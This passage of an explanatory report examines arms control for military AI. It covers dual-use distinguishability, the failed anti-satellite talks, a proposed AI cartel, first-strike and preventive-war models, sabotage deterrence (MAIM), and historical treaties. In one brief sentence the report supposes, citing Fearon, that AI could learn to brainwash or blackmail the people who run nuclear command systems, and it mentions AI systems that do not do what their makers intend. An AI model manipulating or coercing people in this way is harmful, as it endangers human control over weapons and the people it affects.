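| Easy to distinguish, many uses | Warships and aircraft | Agreements possible, with few or no inspections |
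| Hard to distinguish, many uses | Cyber weapons and drones | A "dead zone", where agreements fail |

Vaynman and Volpe tested these expectations on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some technologies changed category over time, so the study has 29 cases. Two were in the easiest category and five were in the dead zone. Six were hard to distinguish but had few uses, and the other 16 were easy to distinguish but had many uses.

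The five dead-zone cases were cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems. In the category that includes warships and aircraft, states limited eight technologies without inspections because intelligence services could tell the weapons from civilian goods. Where states needed inspections, they restricted them. For example, inspectors checking the Korean armistice could count weapons only at certain ports of entry.

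Missiles show that a technology can move between categories. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and civilian space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the inspections in the 1964 American freeze proposal had to cover both. By the early 1970s, space rockets were larger and still took off from well-known sites above ground, while missiles sat in hardened silos. Coe and Vaynman argued that SALT I needed no inspections because satellites had improved. Vaynman and Volpe instead credit the differences between missiles and space rockets, which an American intelligence report described in 1971. Both changes probably helped.

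The pattern is striking, but it has weaknesses as evidence. It rests on only five cases, and the researchers judged each technology's distinguishability and integration themselves. They also acknowledge that other factors affect whether states reach agreements. Hypersonic vehicles, for example, are in a category where an agreement should be possible, but states had other reasons not to want one.

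### The anti-satellite talks, 1978–89

Space technology is the closest precedent for AI, because it moved into the dead zone while the same two rivals were trying to control it. In the 1960s, American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for. A 1966 report concluded that hiding bombs in orbit would be extremely hard. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons there but had no provisions for verification, and American officials were willing to rely on their own intelligence.

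This became harder in the 1970s. Both countries built spacecraft that could dock with others, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Satellites also gained many more uses. Armed forces came to rely on them for navigation and targeting, and companies used them for shipping and surveying.

In 1978 President Carter's administration set out to negotiate a verifiable ban on anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators often asked for the ban to include the Space Shuttle, which had not yet flown. The Soviets feared that it could attack their satellites or even drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. The Americans considered the shuttle civilian and refused, but they struggled to prove that it wasn't a weapon. The Americans also suspected that the Soviet Union might hide weapons on its own satellites.

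The talks had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. In June of that year, the same two governments signed SALT II, which limited missiles, so poor relations cannot fully explain why they failed to agree on satellites.

The Soviet Union made new proposals in the early 1980s. In 1984 President Reagan's administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. Inspections might have helped, but the administration thought they could reveal too much about American military and civilian spacecraft. A third round, from 1987 to 1989, also failed, although the two countries were agreeing to detailed inspections of missiles around the same time.

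In his letter sending the report to Congress, Reagan cited obstacles other than verification, including the variety of threats to American satellites and the danger from Soviet satellites that helped find targets (Reagan Library, 1984). That danger was a reason to want anti-satellite weapons even if verification had been perfect. In a later report hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Reagan stressed that he had wanted such a weapon in service "as soon as possible" since 1982 and complained that Congress was holding it back.

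The temptation to cheat also made verification harder. In a statement released by the CIA, American officials said the United States and its allies relied on only a few important satellites, so even small-scale cheating could be very dangerous. This fits Coe and Vaynman's model, in which a larger gain from cheating requires a better chance of detection. The officials also said a Soviet interceptor had been operational for more than ten years, so the Cold War's tacit restraint on these weapons was incomplete.

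### Why AI may belong in the same category

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone. A drone that picks targets can look the same as one that surveys fields, and the difference may be visible only in the code. Inspectors would therefore need access to the system's inner workings. But AI is also likely to spread through armed forces and the economy, so what inspectors learned from one system could help them understand many others. Maven already supports logistics and budgeting as well as targeting, so an inspection of its targeting functions might reveal how the US military supplies its forces.

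Even full access to a military AI system's code might not be enough to verify that it complies with an arms control agreement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control has relied on physical measurements, which experts from both sides can check against objective standards. Researchers are trying to work out what individual parts of a neural network do, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

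*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) examines how easily military and civilian uses can be told apart in foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. This distinguishability is usually low because the same data, algorithms and computing power can serve both purposes. But it varies a good deal, and problems can arise at every stage from training to use. An agreement might therefore work for one stage or type of system even if a general ban would not.

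*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is more pessimistic. It compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions and concludes that civilian and military AI are inseparable, whereas inspectors of nuclear programs can at least track material and facilities. This is one author's qualitative judgment. Its claim that every civilian advance also increases military potential seems too strong, because a model that reads tumor scans better does not obviously help an army.

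Vaynman and Volpe's evidence is also narrower than their prediction. Their study covers only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. It leaves out technologies that merely improve weapons, such as electricity, and AI mostly belongs with these. Vaynman and Volpe note that most of the excluded technologies would have landed in the dead zone and that states have never agreed to limit them, but they attribute the lack of agreements partly to states having little to gain. The data therefore support pessimism about AI-guided drones and hacking tools more directly than pessimism about AI in general.

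### Where the contrast is weaker

Civilian AI can also produce a nearly winner-take-all race. If one country's companies captured and kept most of the world market, B for civilian AI might fall from 70 to 20, and the prisoner's dilemma would return. The runaway leads in Sytsma's simulations for RAND were economic and involved no fighting. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that economic competition would keep driving AI development even if states restrained their armed forces, and that military competition would do the same if companies agreed to slow down. Miles Brundage, in Perry World House's collection, thinks commercial rivalry is already leading companies to cut corners on safety.

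The success of civilian cooperation looks more modest given that OpenAI can let a British institute test its models without slowing down or giving up its lead. Companies and armed forces might find it about equally hard to accept a limit on how fast they develop AI.

Rivals also share an interest in preventing some military malfunctions. Aldmark would benefit if Brenn's targeting software missed in a war, but not if Brenn's warning software mistook an exercise for an attack. If a race made such errors likely enough, the harm c could rise above 16, and restraint could hold even with B = 20. Restraint in the race game means taking more care, so both states could keep their warning systems and agree only to test them properly. Much of that testing would benefit a state even if its rival did none.

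Finally, some military AI comes with hardware that a rival can see. Warships and cruise missiles have long been easy to tell from civilian goods, and observers could still count them after a software upgrade. A limit on the number of AI-guided missiles might therefore be easier to verify than a limit on what their software may do. But AI could weaken this advantage. A ship with no crew needs no living quarters, so a state could put missiles on an automated cargo ship without changing its appearance much.

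Katzke and Futerman agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they think it has the best prospects for superintelligence. They expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centers that satellites could see, and they note that superintelligence is not yet integrated into anything because nobody has built it. A state could limit what inspectors learned by keeping the project's chips separate from those its armed forces use. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power. A company training its next commercial model might also build very large data centers, so inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were being used for.

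### The proposal for an AI cartel

The line between civilian and military AI is partly a matter of choice, so governments could try to make it clearer. Soviet and American missiles became easy to tell from space rockets because officials put them in silos, which they did to protect the missiles, not to help arms control. In an essay for Perry World House, Vaynman and Volpe propose separating military from civilian AI on purpose, through an "AI cartel", a small group of leading states and companies that would set standards to keep the two distinct.

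The cartel might require military systems to carry a digital watermark that inspectors could verify, or to run on special chips and separate networks. It might also require military systems, but not civilian ones, to make decisions in a way that people can follow. Members would audit one another and refuse to supply military AI to countries that did not follow the standards, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts nuclear exports.

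Vaynman and Volpe think a small group would work better than one or two leading states acting alone, because too many countries and companies can develop AI. They give three reasons why companies might join:

- Customers may pay more for certified products, as they do for wood certified by the Forest Stewardship Council.
- Companies may fear losing business if they stay out. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year.
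- Governments can provide help that companies cannot easily replace, such as the customs checks that support the Kimberley Process for diamonds.

A watermark would help most with systems that their owners are willing to disclose. If Brenn wanted to deploy targeting software secretly, it would leave the watermark out, and Aldmark would still have to find the software among Brenn's civilian programs. Special military chips have the same weakness, because a state that broke the rules could probably use ordinary commercial computers instead, like those in the drones at Zaporizhzhia.

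The standards could still make large-scale cheating harder. An army that built its training and supply system around marked equipment would have to run a second, unmarked system in secret, and any unmarked weapon a rival discovered would be evidence of cheating. Vaynman and Volpe compare this with Iran, which found it harder to hide its nuclear program because it had already accepted inspections.

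The proposal also depends on the size of the first-mover advantage. Vaynman and Volpe think the temptation to cheat could stop anyone from joining unless any secret lead would be short and bring only a limited advantage. For the proposal to work, the first state to develop AGI must not be able to eliminate its rivals, and a state must not gain much lasting security by making its weapons look civilian. The rules must also protect companies' secrets. Vaynman and Volpe's earlier *Dual Use Deception* suggested a different approach to technologies in the dead zone, in which states agree on how to behave instead of on what to build.

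## Does military AI reward striking first?

Standards like those of the proposed AI cartel would take years to set up, and a state that feared its rival's AI might attack before then. It might attack preemptively, because it thinks whoever attacks first is more likely to win, or preventively, because it expects its rival to grow much stronger and would rather fight now. There is little evidence so far that AI makes a preemptive attack worthwhile, at least against a nuclear power. Preventive attack is the greater worry, since a state may attack merely because it believes its rival is about to pull ahead.

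### When the first blow pays

James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), compares preemption to a standoff between two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. Repeated dealings helped in RAND's race game because a cheated state could retaliate later, but a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate.

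Suppose Aldmark and Brenn both claim some fishing waters, and the winner of a war would take them all. The waters are worth 1 in total. Four quantities matter:

- p_f is Aldmark's chance of winning if it attacks first.
- p_s is Aldmark's chance of winning if Brenn attacks first.
- c_A is what a war would cost Aldmark, measured against the value of the waters.
- c_B is what a war would cost Brenn, measured the same way.

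Aldmark can expect p_f − c_A from attacking, so it won't accept a smaller share in peacetime. Brenn can expect 1 − p_s − c_B from attacking, and won't accept less than that either. A peaceful division is possible only if these two minimum shares add up to no more than 1, which simplifies to

p_f − p_s ≤ c_A + c_B

In other words, the gap between a state's chance of winning if it strikes first and its chance if it strikes second must not exceed the combined costs of war. The table shows two cases in which war would cost each state 0.10.

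| | Smaller gap | Larger gap |
|---|---|---|
| Aldmark's chance if it attacks first | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Aldmark's chance if Brenn attacks first | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Gap between the two chances | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Combined costs of war | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Smallest share Aldmark will accept | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Smallest share Brenn will accept | 0.45 | 0.50 |

With the smaller gap, any division that gives Aldmark between 50 and 55 percent of the waters keeps the peace. If striking first made no difference, and Aldmark's chance of winning were always 52.5 percent, the range would be four times as wide, from 42.5 to 62.5 percent.

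With the larger gap, the shares the two states would need add up to 110 percent of the waters, so no division is safe. Both would still prefer an even split to a war. If they attacked at the same moment and Aldmark had a 55 percent chance of winning, for instance, Aldmark could expect 0.45 and Brenn 0.35. But both states know that Aldmark could get 0.60 by attacking first, compared with 0.50 from an even split.

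Fearon doubts that such extreme cases explain many wars. In July 1914, European leaders had extreme views about the advantage of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. A first-strike advantage more often raises the risk of war by narrowing the range of safe bargains. States then have to find one of those bargains while bluffing about their strength. In 1904, Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of beating Russia if it attacked at once. Russian leaders were almost certain that Russia would win and refused to make real concessions. Japan could not correct them by revealing its plan, because doing so might have spoiled the plan. A state with secret military software would have the same difficulty, since demonstrating the software would also show its rival what to fix.

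### How AI could widen the gap

At most, striking first turns certain defeat into certain victory, so the advantage is worth no more than the disputed prize. If the two states' combined losses from war would exceed the prize's value, no first-strike advantage can rule out a peaceful bargain. Losses in a nuclear war would usually be far greater than that. AI could change this if it let an attacker disable its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could launch them. The attacker would then be more likely to win and would also escape retaliation.

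Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find, and Russia and three NATO countries rely on them. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast by 2030. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. In this scenario, before the last of them first went to sea, sensing technology would be fifty years beyond what planners would have expected by the end of its service life.

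That scenario is not a forecast. Engineers have long tried to use AI to pick out the faint magnetic disturbance caused by a submarine's hull. AI has also shown promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which could make very sensitive detectors practical at sea. But nobody had confirmed a breakthrough when the paper appeared in February 2026.

An attacker could also disable the networks that carry launch orders instead of attacking the missiles themselves. The latest models can break into a well-built simulated company network when nobody is defending it. In an essay for Perry World House, Fearon proposes cutting nuclear command systems off from all other networks. He admits he has no solution if AI learns to brainwash or blackmail the people who run those systems.

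Faster decisions could matter most in a conventional war. If Aldmark's software can plan a strike on every Brennish airfield in minutes, Brenn has less time to scatter its aircraft after the first warning. Pruet and colleagues interviewed national security leaders, several of whom worried that AI would shorten the time for decisions. The pace of American strikes on Iran doesn't show that striking first made the difference. Speed also gives leaders less time to recognize a false alarm. The 2024 US–Chinese pledge on human control of nuclear weapons could reduce that danger.

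Fearon doubts that AI will make a disarming nuclear strike a good gamble. An enormous number of things would have to go right on the first attempt, and the attacker could never test the whole operation. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whom Fearon cites, goes further and argues that no computer could combine data from different sensors well enough to locate every weapon. His argument is strongest for weapons that no sensor has picked up, such as a hidden submarine, because software can't locate them without data. Even if he is right, a desperate government might still attack without being sure of finding every weapon.

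A state whose missiles became vulnerable could also find other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon suggests that it might smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities in advance, as criminals smuggle drugs. This might preserve deterrence, but it would probably be more dangerous than keeping the weapons on submarines. Fearon accepts that a race to restore deterrence would carry its own risks.

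### How AI could make waiting safer

AI could also narrow the gap by giving defenders more warning. According to Pruet and colleagues, AI systems can now forecast world events about as accurately as experts. A forecast that Aldmark is likely to attack this month is less precise than a radar signal, but it might arrive early enough for Brenn to move its aircraft into shelters. Pruet and colleagues also warn that better information can make a government overconfident or expose weaknesses in a rival's defenses, so the same tools could encourage an attack.

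A force that spreads out is harder to destroy in a single attack. A RAND report by Burdette and colleagues, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), recommends that the US military use AI to support large numbers of forces, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command" (letting junior officers decide how to carry out their orders). Each of these would leave an attacker with fewer targets whose loss could decide a war. The report calls its assessment preliminary.

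Fearon adds that even a very intelligent machine can't predict which plan a general will choose if the general decides by flipping a coin in private. The crew of a mobile missile launcher could choose its next hiding place the same way, though sensors might still spot the launcher once it moved.

Better hacking models can also strengthen cyber defense, though the UK's tests can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more. Rivals may want each other's networks to be secure. In another essay for Perry World House, Miles Brundage argues that the United States and China would each, on the whole, prefer the other to have strong nuclear security rather than weak.

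### Attacking before a rival pulls ahead

A state with no first-strike advantage may still want to attack because it would be weaker in a later war. Fearon explains this as a commitment problem. A rising state may sincerely offer its rival a generous settlement, but it cannot commit to honoring it once it is strong enough to demand more.

Suppose the fishing waters are now worth 1 a year. If each year counts for 10 percent less than the year before, they are worth 10 in total. Each state would lose 1 by fighting a war, even if it won. Brenn has a 70 percent chance of winning a war this year, but Aldmark is about to deploy new AI that will permanently cut Brenn's chance to 30 percent.

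If Brenn attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If it waits, Aldmark will offer it only as much as it could get by fighting next year, which is 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, or 1.8 in today's terms. Even if Aldmark gives Brenn all of the waters this year, waiting is worth at most 2.8, so Brenn attacks.

Both states would do better if Brenn kept 65 percent of the waters forever. That would be worth 6.5 to Brenn and 3.5 to Aldmark, which can expect only 2 from a war. But next year Aldmark could demand more, and Brenn would have to give in.

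Brenn knows exactly what Aldmark wants and how strong it will be. It attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it never expects Aldmark to attack. More openness would not solve this problem. Sarah Kreps, also writing for Perry World House, argues that a fast and visible move to AGI could be safer than a slow and secretive one, because uncertainty about capabilities and intentions causes miscalculation. Such visibility could reduce the danger of preemption, but a state that clearly sees a rival's coming advantage could be more tempted to launch a preventive attack.

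In 1914, German leaders were in a position like Brenn's. They feared Russia's growing army. A stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and might have destabilized Germany's ally Austria-Hungary, and Russia could not have credibly promised to hold back. Fearon does not think this fear caused the war by itself, because German leaders apparently hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. But the fear made them more willing to risk war.

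Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism causes preventive war and preemptive attack. The remedies can still differ. Aircraft shelters might stop a surprise attack, but they wouldn't reassure a state that expected to be much weaker next year.

### Gradual and abrupt advantages

Whether Brenn attacks depends on how quickly it falls behind. Suppose its chance of winning falls from 70 to 30 percent over ten years, by 4 points a year. Attacking now is still worth 6. If Brenn waits a year, it can expect 0.66 × 10 − 1 = 5.6 from a war then, which is worth 5.04 today. Aldmark can add up to 1 by letting Brenn have the waters this year, for a total of 6.04. That is just enough to prevent an attack, and preventing one gets easier in later years.

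Pruet and colleagues draw the same contrast. In their scenario, a leading state can race ahead or agree to keep rough parity, and a lagging state can attack the leader's AI or wait. If AI improves gradually as countries invest more in it, the lagging state loses by attacking and can bear the consequences of waiting. But if AI improves abruptly and quickly brings a decisive advantage, the lagging state has a much stronger reason to attack. They also describe a middle case, "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas.

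Pruet and colleagues give cybersecurity as an example of the middle case, and the sudden jump in the UK's later network tests fits it. But a jump in one skill does not necessarily produce a jump in military power. They do not claim to know which case will prove right, but they think a state will be less likely to attack if it believes it will have time to respond to a rival's new AI.

If AI does bring a decisive advantage, the commitment problem becomes severe. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that states keep agreements partly because breaking one would lose them trade and allies. A state that could defeat everyone else would have little reason to fear those losses.

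Fearon mentions one way out, which is for the rising state to give away some of its new strength. European powers sometimes did this by letting rivals make compensating territorial gains. Aldmark could give Brenn access to its models or chips. It could share a copy of a model without losing its own, but Brenn would have to believe that Aldmark wasn't keeping a better one.

### Would threats of sabotage deter a bid for dominance?

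*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes keeping the peace through deterrence. It argues that if one state tried to dominate the world through AI, rivals afraid of falling behind would sabotage the project before it succeeded. A state that expected this would have less reason to try. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can answer an attack by destroying the attacker. The sabotage could start with covert interference and escalate through cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers.

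Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should. The prediction could be right even if the recommendation is bad. Either way, the threat works only if states can see each other's projects, disable them and keep the conflict limited.

Rivals may not know how close a project is to success. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, warn that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that any race to superintelligence carries this risk, with or without MAIM. That may be true, but it doesn't show that threats would work despite poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja also recommend inspections and other transparency measures, but rivals would first have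 to agree to these.

The trigger for an attack is also unclear. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a line at fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. Another critic, David Abecassis, objects that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years, and that a vague line can still deter. For example, nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly how it would respond. But unlike a blackout, a handover of research to AI could happen inside a laboratory without any outward sign.

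The ability to disable a project looks more plausible, at least for now. The data centers that train leading models cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most laboratories have weak security and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists earlier sabotage of nuclear programs in Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. These cases show that sabotage is possible, but North Korea got nuclear weapons anyway, and none of the three tests mutual deterrence between two states that can sabotage each other very well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that an attack has to prevent superintelligence, not just damage a building.

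Defenses may also improve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only missile strikes could stop them, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project would take time and money away from research and would warn rivals of its owner's intentions. They advise states not to protect projects so heavily that it looks like escalation. But weak security also makes models easier to steal, and Brundage thinks the United States and China share an interest in keeping the most capable models away from terrorists and smaller states.

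Even a credible threat might not deter a state, because, as Rehman and colleagues point out, a state that halts its project loses it just as it would if rivals destroyed it. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to Aldmark and an attempt costs 5. If the worst outcome is that Brenn destroys the project, Aldmark should try whenever its chance of success is above 5 percent. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats could still slow the project and steer Aldmark toward less dangerous methods, which is a more modest claim than deterrence and a more convincing one.

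Keeping the conflict limited is the hardest part. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree in advance on a ladder of responses, so that a minor cyberattack serves as a warning rather than starting a war. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive, while Hendrycks and Khoja call it self-defense against a bid for total power. A state under attack may not see it as self-defense, especially if missiles land on its territory. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of sabotage.

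### Sabotage as the outcome of the game

Under MAIM, a threat of sabotage succeeds if nobody has to carry it out. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, models the competition between the United States and China and finds a worse result. In the simplest version of the model, a one-round prisoner's dilemma, both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but the dominant outcome is that each sabotages the other.

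Suppose each country gains 10 from AI if there is no sabotage. Sabotage reduces the victim's gain by 5 and increases the saboteur's by a net 2.

| Choices | Aldmark | Brenn |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sabotages | 10 | 10 |
| Only Aldmark sabotages | 12 | 5 |
| Both sabotage | 7 | 7 |

Each state does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both end up with 7 instead of 10. Aldmark can't avoid an attack by holding back, because Brenn gains from sabotage whether or not Aldmark is seeking dominance. A threat deters only if the other side can escape it by complying. To reach the outcome Hendrycks and colleagues want instead of Root's, each state would have to be able to see whether the other was seeking dominance, and gain by leaving it alone if it wasn't.

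Root then adds AGI "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the option of a preemptive strike, each of which makes the competition more intense and less stable. In the earlier RAND race game, by contrast, repeated rounds could support restraint through the threat of future punishment. In Root's last version, the countries also face growing shared dangers, such as misuse, the spread of AGI to others and systems that don't do what their makers intend. These dangers could create conditions for cooperation against AGI's spread.

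### Does fear help or hinder an agreement?

Fear of war makes an agreement more valuable, which increases the surplus, S, in Coe and Vaynman's model. It can also give the leading state a reason to negotiate. If Aldmark believes that Brenn could and would wreck its data centers, it might accept limits it would otherwise have refused. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states won't rush to build inspection systems without such a reason, and that a standoff could provide one.

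Fear of a first strike also worsens the trade-off between transparency and security, because what inspectors learn about Aldmark's data centers is most useful to Brenn when striking first gives an advantage. States can shelter or disperse their own forces to reduce the danger of a first strike without disclosing anything. They have no similar way to ease the fear of falling behind, which lessens only if they trust an agreement to stop the leader from extending its lead.

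Such an agreement seems feasible if AI brings power gradually and both states remain able to hurt each other. The lagging state can then wait, and the leader gains by reassuring it. If power comes abruptly, fear is more likely to prevent an agreement, because the lagging state must act before it is too late and the leader may expect to be safe from its rival soon.

The timing of any threat therefore matters. Brundage distinguishes an attack that happens partly because states have not agreed on standards from a threat of force against a state that breaks agreed standards. If the standards come first, Brenn can tell Aldmark what would provoke an attack and, just as usefully, what would not.

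## Have states given up weapons that promised an advantage?

Governments have tried to limit new weapons since the 19th century, often while some still hoped to gain by getting those weapons first. They have sometimes succeeded, mostly with weapons they did not value highly or in races they doubted they could win. The six attempts described here, made between 1899 and 1995, include no clear case of a state giving up a lead it considered both decisive and lasting.

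### What makes a limit likely to hold

Lamberth and Scharre explain the success or failure of arms control by how desirable and how feasible it is. Desirability depends mostly on a weapon's military value, which states weigh against its "horribleness". A weapon is horrible in this sense if it causes especially cruel wounds, kills civilians along with soldiers, or makes crises and arms races more dangerous. Feasibility depends on four conditions:

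- The rule is clear, so everyone knows what it forbids.
- Armed forces can keep to the rule in practice.
- Each state can find out whether the others are complying.
- Only a few states need to agree.

CNAS considers military value the most important influence on whether states want to limit a weapon. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, yet most states have given up chemical weapons while the nuclear powers have kept their bombs. The legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof had also concluded from past cases that the most effective weapons are the hardest to regulate.

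A rule can fail even if both sides want it. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany each held back from bombing the other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended. Rules that allow a weapon against some targets but not others have generally done worse in wartime than complete bans, which soldiers are less likely to break by accident.

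Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 as evidence that fear of retaliation sustains restraint. Morrow found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did the same.

New weapons add a further difficulty, because nobody knows yet how useful they will be. Governments may avoid committing to limits, or write rules based on wrong guesses about how people will use the weapons. But armed forces find it easier to give up a weapon they don't yet rely on.

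### Poison gas, 1899–1945

At The Hague in 1899, most of the great powers promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. The United States refused. Its naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, argued that nobody had yet built a practical gas shell, so nobody could know whether it would be crueler than other weapons.

Germany had the world's strongest chemical industry when the First World War began. On April 22, 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, its soldiers opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over the French lines. Lamberth and Scharre consider this technically legal, because the 1899 Hague declaration covered only gas spread by projectiles. But the Hague rules of 1907 banned poison in general, which weakened Germany's legal case.

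Germany hoped that gas would win the war, and French experiments with tear gas may have encouraged it. The attack opened a gap several miles wide, but German commanders had few reserves ready to advance through it. Allied troops soon had simple masks, and Britain released its own chlorine at Loos five months later. Germany gained another lead in July 1917, when it introduced mustard gas. France took about eleven months to respond with the same weapon, but neither lead decided the war.

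The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war by any method, but states could still make and store it. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that they would stop observing the protocol if an enemy broke it, so in effect they promised only not to use gas first. This made inspections much less important, because a state could hide a stockpile but not a large gas attack, and its enemies could keep their own stockpiles to respond.

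Germany led in chemical weapons during the Second World War because its chemists had discovered nerve agents, which kill in much smaller doses than mustard gas. The Allies had no nerve agents, but Hitler's advisers believed they probably did, which is partly why Germany never used them in battle. The Allies could also have attacked German cities with older gases. Germany murdered people in its camps with gas on an enormous scale, but as CNAS notes, it never used gas against powers that could retaliate with it. In the 1930s, Italy had used mustard gas in Ethiopia against an army that had none.

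Low military value doesn't fully explain why armies refrained from using gas, because even the threat of it forces soldiers to fight in masks, which restrict their breathing and spoil their aim. Armies gave up a useful weapon when they expected the enemy to retaliate with it. A lead in gas weapons could not overcome that fear if the army that held it didn't know it was ahead.

### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

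Britain had the strongest navy in the world after the First World War, but the United States was building ships faster and could better afford an arms race. President Woodrow Wilson had set out to build "incomparably the greatest navy in the world", and his successor, Warren Harding, at first continued the program.

On November 12, 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes surprised an international conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, the largest and most heavily armed warships. Fifteen were older ships, and the other 15 were still being built, with over $330 million already spent on them. Under his offer, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), Britain and Japan would make cuts in return, and all three countries would stop building capital ships for at least ten years.

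The proposed cuts were about 846,000 tons for the United States, 583,000 for Britain and 449,000 for Japan. The United States gave up 771,000 tons in the final agreement, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012).

The conference produced the *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922), better known as the Washington Naval Treaty. It set these limits on the total tonnage of each power's capital ships:

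| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Share of the American limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100 percent |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100 percent |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60 percent |
| France | 175,000 | 33 percent |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33 percent |

No new capital ship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

The United States gave up a lead in warship construction, but it might never have been able to finish the ships. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* recounts that Congress had voted overwhelmingly for talks to reduce naval spending, while President Harding still wanted six new battle cruisers. He told a friendly journalist that if the other powers refused to agree, the United States would race them. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, one of the American delegates, expected them to refuse and take the blame, which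 would have given Harding a better chance of getting his ships through Congress.

Britain and Japan expected to do badly in a naval race. Britain's economy shrank by 9.7 percent in 1921, and Prime Minister David Lloyd George suspected that capital ships were obsolete anyway. Japan's naval budget had risen from 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, almost a third of all national spending. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, had pushed for the build-up but concluded that Japan couldn't afford to continue.

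They still had to agree on ratios. Japanese planners wanted 70 percent of American strength, and the Americans insisted on 60. Katō accepted 60 on condition that the United States and Britain stopped fortifying their bases in much of the western Pacific. Hughes agreed readily, because he didn't expect Congress to pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines. Japan accepted a smaller fleet but became dominant in its own waters. American codebreakers read the Japanese delegation's messages during the talks, though the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, rates the value of what they learned as mixed.

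Coe and Vaynman showed that spies and reporters were enough to check compliance. The proposal left aircraft out because builders could easily adapt commercial planes for naval use. The treaty also tried to keep merchant ships distinct from warships. In peacetime, owners could strengthen a merchant ship's decks to carry guns of up to six inches but could not otherwise prepare it for conversion into a warship.

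The competition partly moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited their size and guns but not their number. The powers met again in 1927 and 1930 to try to limit the number as well.

Many Japanese naval leaders resented the lower ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Saito, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, explained that his government wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish or sharply limit offensive warships. Hull (1934), in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, expressed regret but acknowledged that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. Time reported that, under its terms, the treaty would lapse on December 31, 1936.

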